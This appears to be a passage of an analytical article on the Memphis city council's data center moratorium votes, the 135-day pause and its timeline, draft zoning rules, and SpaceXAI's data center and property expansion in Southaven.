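Legal doubts are the best-documented reason for second thoughts. Janika White raised them in August, according to the Memphis Flyer, and the council's attorney raised them in September. The early October dismissal of DC Blox's suit against Nashville did not resolve them.

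The longer term may also have lost the measure votes. A member who accepted one year could reasonably object to 18 months, because developers would lose more time and a longer freeze is harder to defend in court. With the vote tied 6–6, one member with that objection would have been enough to defeat the measure.

The 135-day proposal also gave members another way to respond to residents. In August, they could only support a moratorium or do nothing, but by October 20 they could vote against the moratorium and still support a pause. At least one member did so, if the same 12 members took part in both votes.

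Rhonda Logan argued that the council controls only land use. This suggests that the remedy is a change to the zoning code, and that a pause is useful only for as long as it takes to write one. That reasoning would support either measure, so it does not show how she voted.

### What the short pause covers

The 135-day ordinance halts data center approvals while the council reviews zoning and other issues, according to West Kentucky Star. In October, Mayor Paul Young defended it as a pause on new applications. A halt on approvals would also hold up developers who had already applied, while a pause on new applications would not.

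| Developer's situation | If the pause stops only approvals | If the pause stops only new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Application already pending | Must wait | Can go ahead |
| Application not yet filed | Can file but must wait for a decision | Cannot file |

The August ordinance would have blocked both steps. If the shorter version leaves out the ban on accepting applications, a developer could file during the pause and later argue that the old rules apply to its project, as DC Blox tried to do in Nashville.

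On either description, the pause almost certainly does not stop Minihard, which was even further along by then than when the council took up the August ordinance. At most, it might delay a late permit. There is no sign that the pause affects Colossus 1 or Macrohard.

The pause could affect another SpaceXAI building on the Memphis side of the campus, which would need city approvals. Minihard takes up little of its parcel, so there may be room for another building there.

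### When the 135 days end

The pause ends on March 4, 2027, if the ordinance took effect on the day of the October 20 vote. If it took effect two weeks later, for example, the pause would run until March 18.

The procedure is also unclear. A Memphis ordinance needs three readings, and the 135-day pause was not the measure the council took up in August. Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers* describes "a pair of data center moratorium proposals", which suggests that the pause was a separate item rather than an amendment to the August measure. It may have had its earlier readings as one of the September alternatives. If October 20 was only its first reading, and the other two followed at two-week intervals, the pause would have begun on November 17 and would end on April 1.

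The earlier date, March 4, is more likely. West Kentucky Star wrote two days after the vote that the council had "passed an ordinance that halts data center approval", which would be wrong if two more votes remained. A developer would still need the effective date in the ordinance itself to know when the city can approve a project again.

The pause is much shorter than the one it replaced. It lasts about four and a half months, about a quarter of the 18 months that the council most likely rejected. Protect Our Aquifer had wanted 12 months for writing rules.

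### The draft data center rules

The Division of Planning and Development, whose staff handled Minihard's permit application, is also responsible for drafting the new rules. By early December, it had presented a proposal to the council, whose members "had some pressing questions", according to Daily Memphian's *A first look at proposed data center regulations in Memphis*. The presentation was on a Tuesday. Judging by the order of the outlet's articles, it was probably December 1, about six weeks after the vote.

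If so, the council had about 13 weeks left before March 4. The August ordinance took nine weeks from first reading to last. If the new rules had their first reading on December 15 and moved at the same speed, the council would take its final vote on February 16, 16 days before the pause ends. A two-week postponement, like the one on October 6, would reduce that margin to two days.

The city would then have to extend the pause or let developers apply under the existing code.

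It is unclear whether the draft would require planning staff to notify the council when a company applies to build a data center. This would add fairly little work, since staff already receive the applications. But if data centers remained a by-right use on industrial land, council members would still have no vote on another project like Minihard, even if they knew about it in advance.

To get a vote, the council would have to require special approval for data centers, at least above a certain size. A third option is to keep by-right approval but set fixed limits on noise, distance from homes and similar matters, which staff could enforce.

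All three approaches require the code to classify data centers as a separate kind of building. Venard Asongayi, the planning director of Olive Branch, Mississippi, told Strebig that the zoning language in Memphis and Southaven was a problem because of how it classifies warehouses and industrial zones. A data center can need far more than an ordinary warehouse does. Olive Branch, which is near Southaven, passed significant restrictions on data centers on August 18, the same day as the first reading in Memphis.

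### SpaceXAI's expansion in Southaven

Southaven's code still treats data centers as a kind of warehouse. SpaceXAI's next building there qualified because the city's industrial zoning allows storage warehouses, including "data storage". The building would have more than twice the floor area of Minihard. Its 51-acre site, at 8425 Tulane Road, is directly across from the company's power plant and about a mile from Minihard.

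The city had used the land for police and fire training before the swap with SpaceXAI. "They made an offer the city couldn't really refuse," said Alderman Charlie Hoots, who opposed the building's design. He told Strebig he was concerned that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished."

Within two weeks of the Memphis votes, Musk wrote on X that two sites at Colossus 2 were making good progress. He expected one, Gun Range, to be operational by the end of November and the other, Spam, in December. Harress (2026) explains in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that the second site is named after the Spam canned-meat plant that the data center will eventually replace.

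Gun Range is almost certainly the building at 8425 Tulane Road. The name fits a former police training site, and Harress describes only Spam as previously unreported. If the two are the same, SpaceXAI has six known data centers in the area, not seven:

| City | Data centers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis | Colossus 1, Macrohard, Minihard | 3 |
| Southaven | Macroharder, Gun Range, Spam | 3 |

Harress also writes that "the broader Southaven development" is expected to include six data centers. That figure matches the table only if it includes the three in Memphis. Otherwise, the company has plans in Southaven that it has not announced.

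Musk's dates look optimistic. The end of November was three months after Southaven approved the design of 8425 Tulane Road, and construction of the data hall had not begun by mid-September. Minihard, with less than half the floor area, took about five months to build. A December start at Spam is also hard to reconcile with a plan to replace the meat plant "eventually", unless the company begins on another part of the property. Musk may have meant that the first chips would be running by then.

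News of Spam came out much as news of Minihard had in July. Before Musk's post, The Mississippi Independent, the outlet Harress writes for, had asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state's environmental regulator to confirm the plans for Spam. None provided answers. A notice requirement in Memphis would not have covered Spam, because it would apply only to projects inside the city.

The company is also buying property around the campus. Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI continues Southaven buying spree, but some homeowners feel 'lowballed' by offers* reports that a subsidiary has bought seven homes and more land in the Southaven area. A much larger purchase may follow. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceX buying out 418 homes near flagship AI data center*, the company will buy only from owners who drop out of a lawsuit over noise, probably the proposed class action that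 three Southaven residents filed in June. If so, the purchases could reduce the number of people suing as well as the number living close to the turbines.

Memphis cannot regulate any of this with its zoning code. A strict code could keep the next data center off the Whitehaven part of Tulane Road, but SpaceXAI could build it farther down, as it already plans to do at 8425 Tulane Road.
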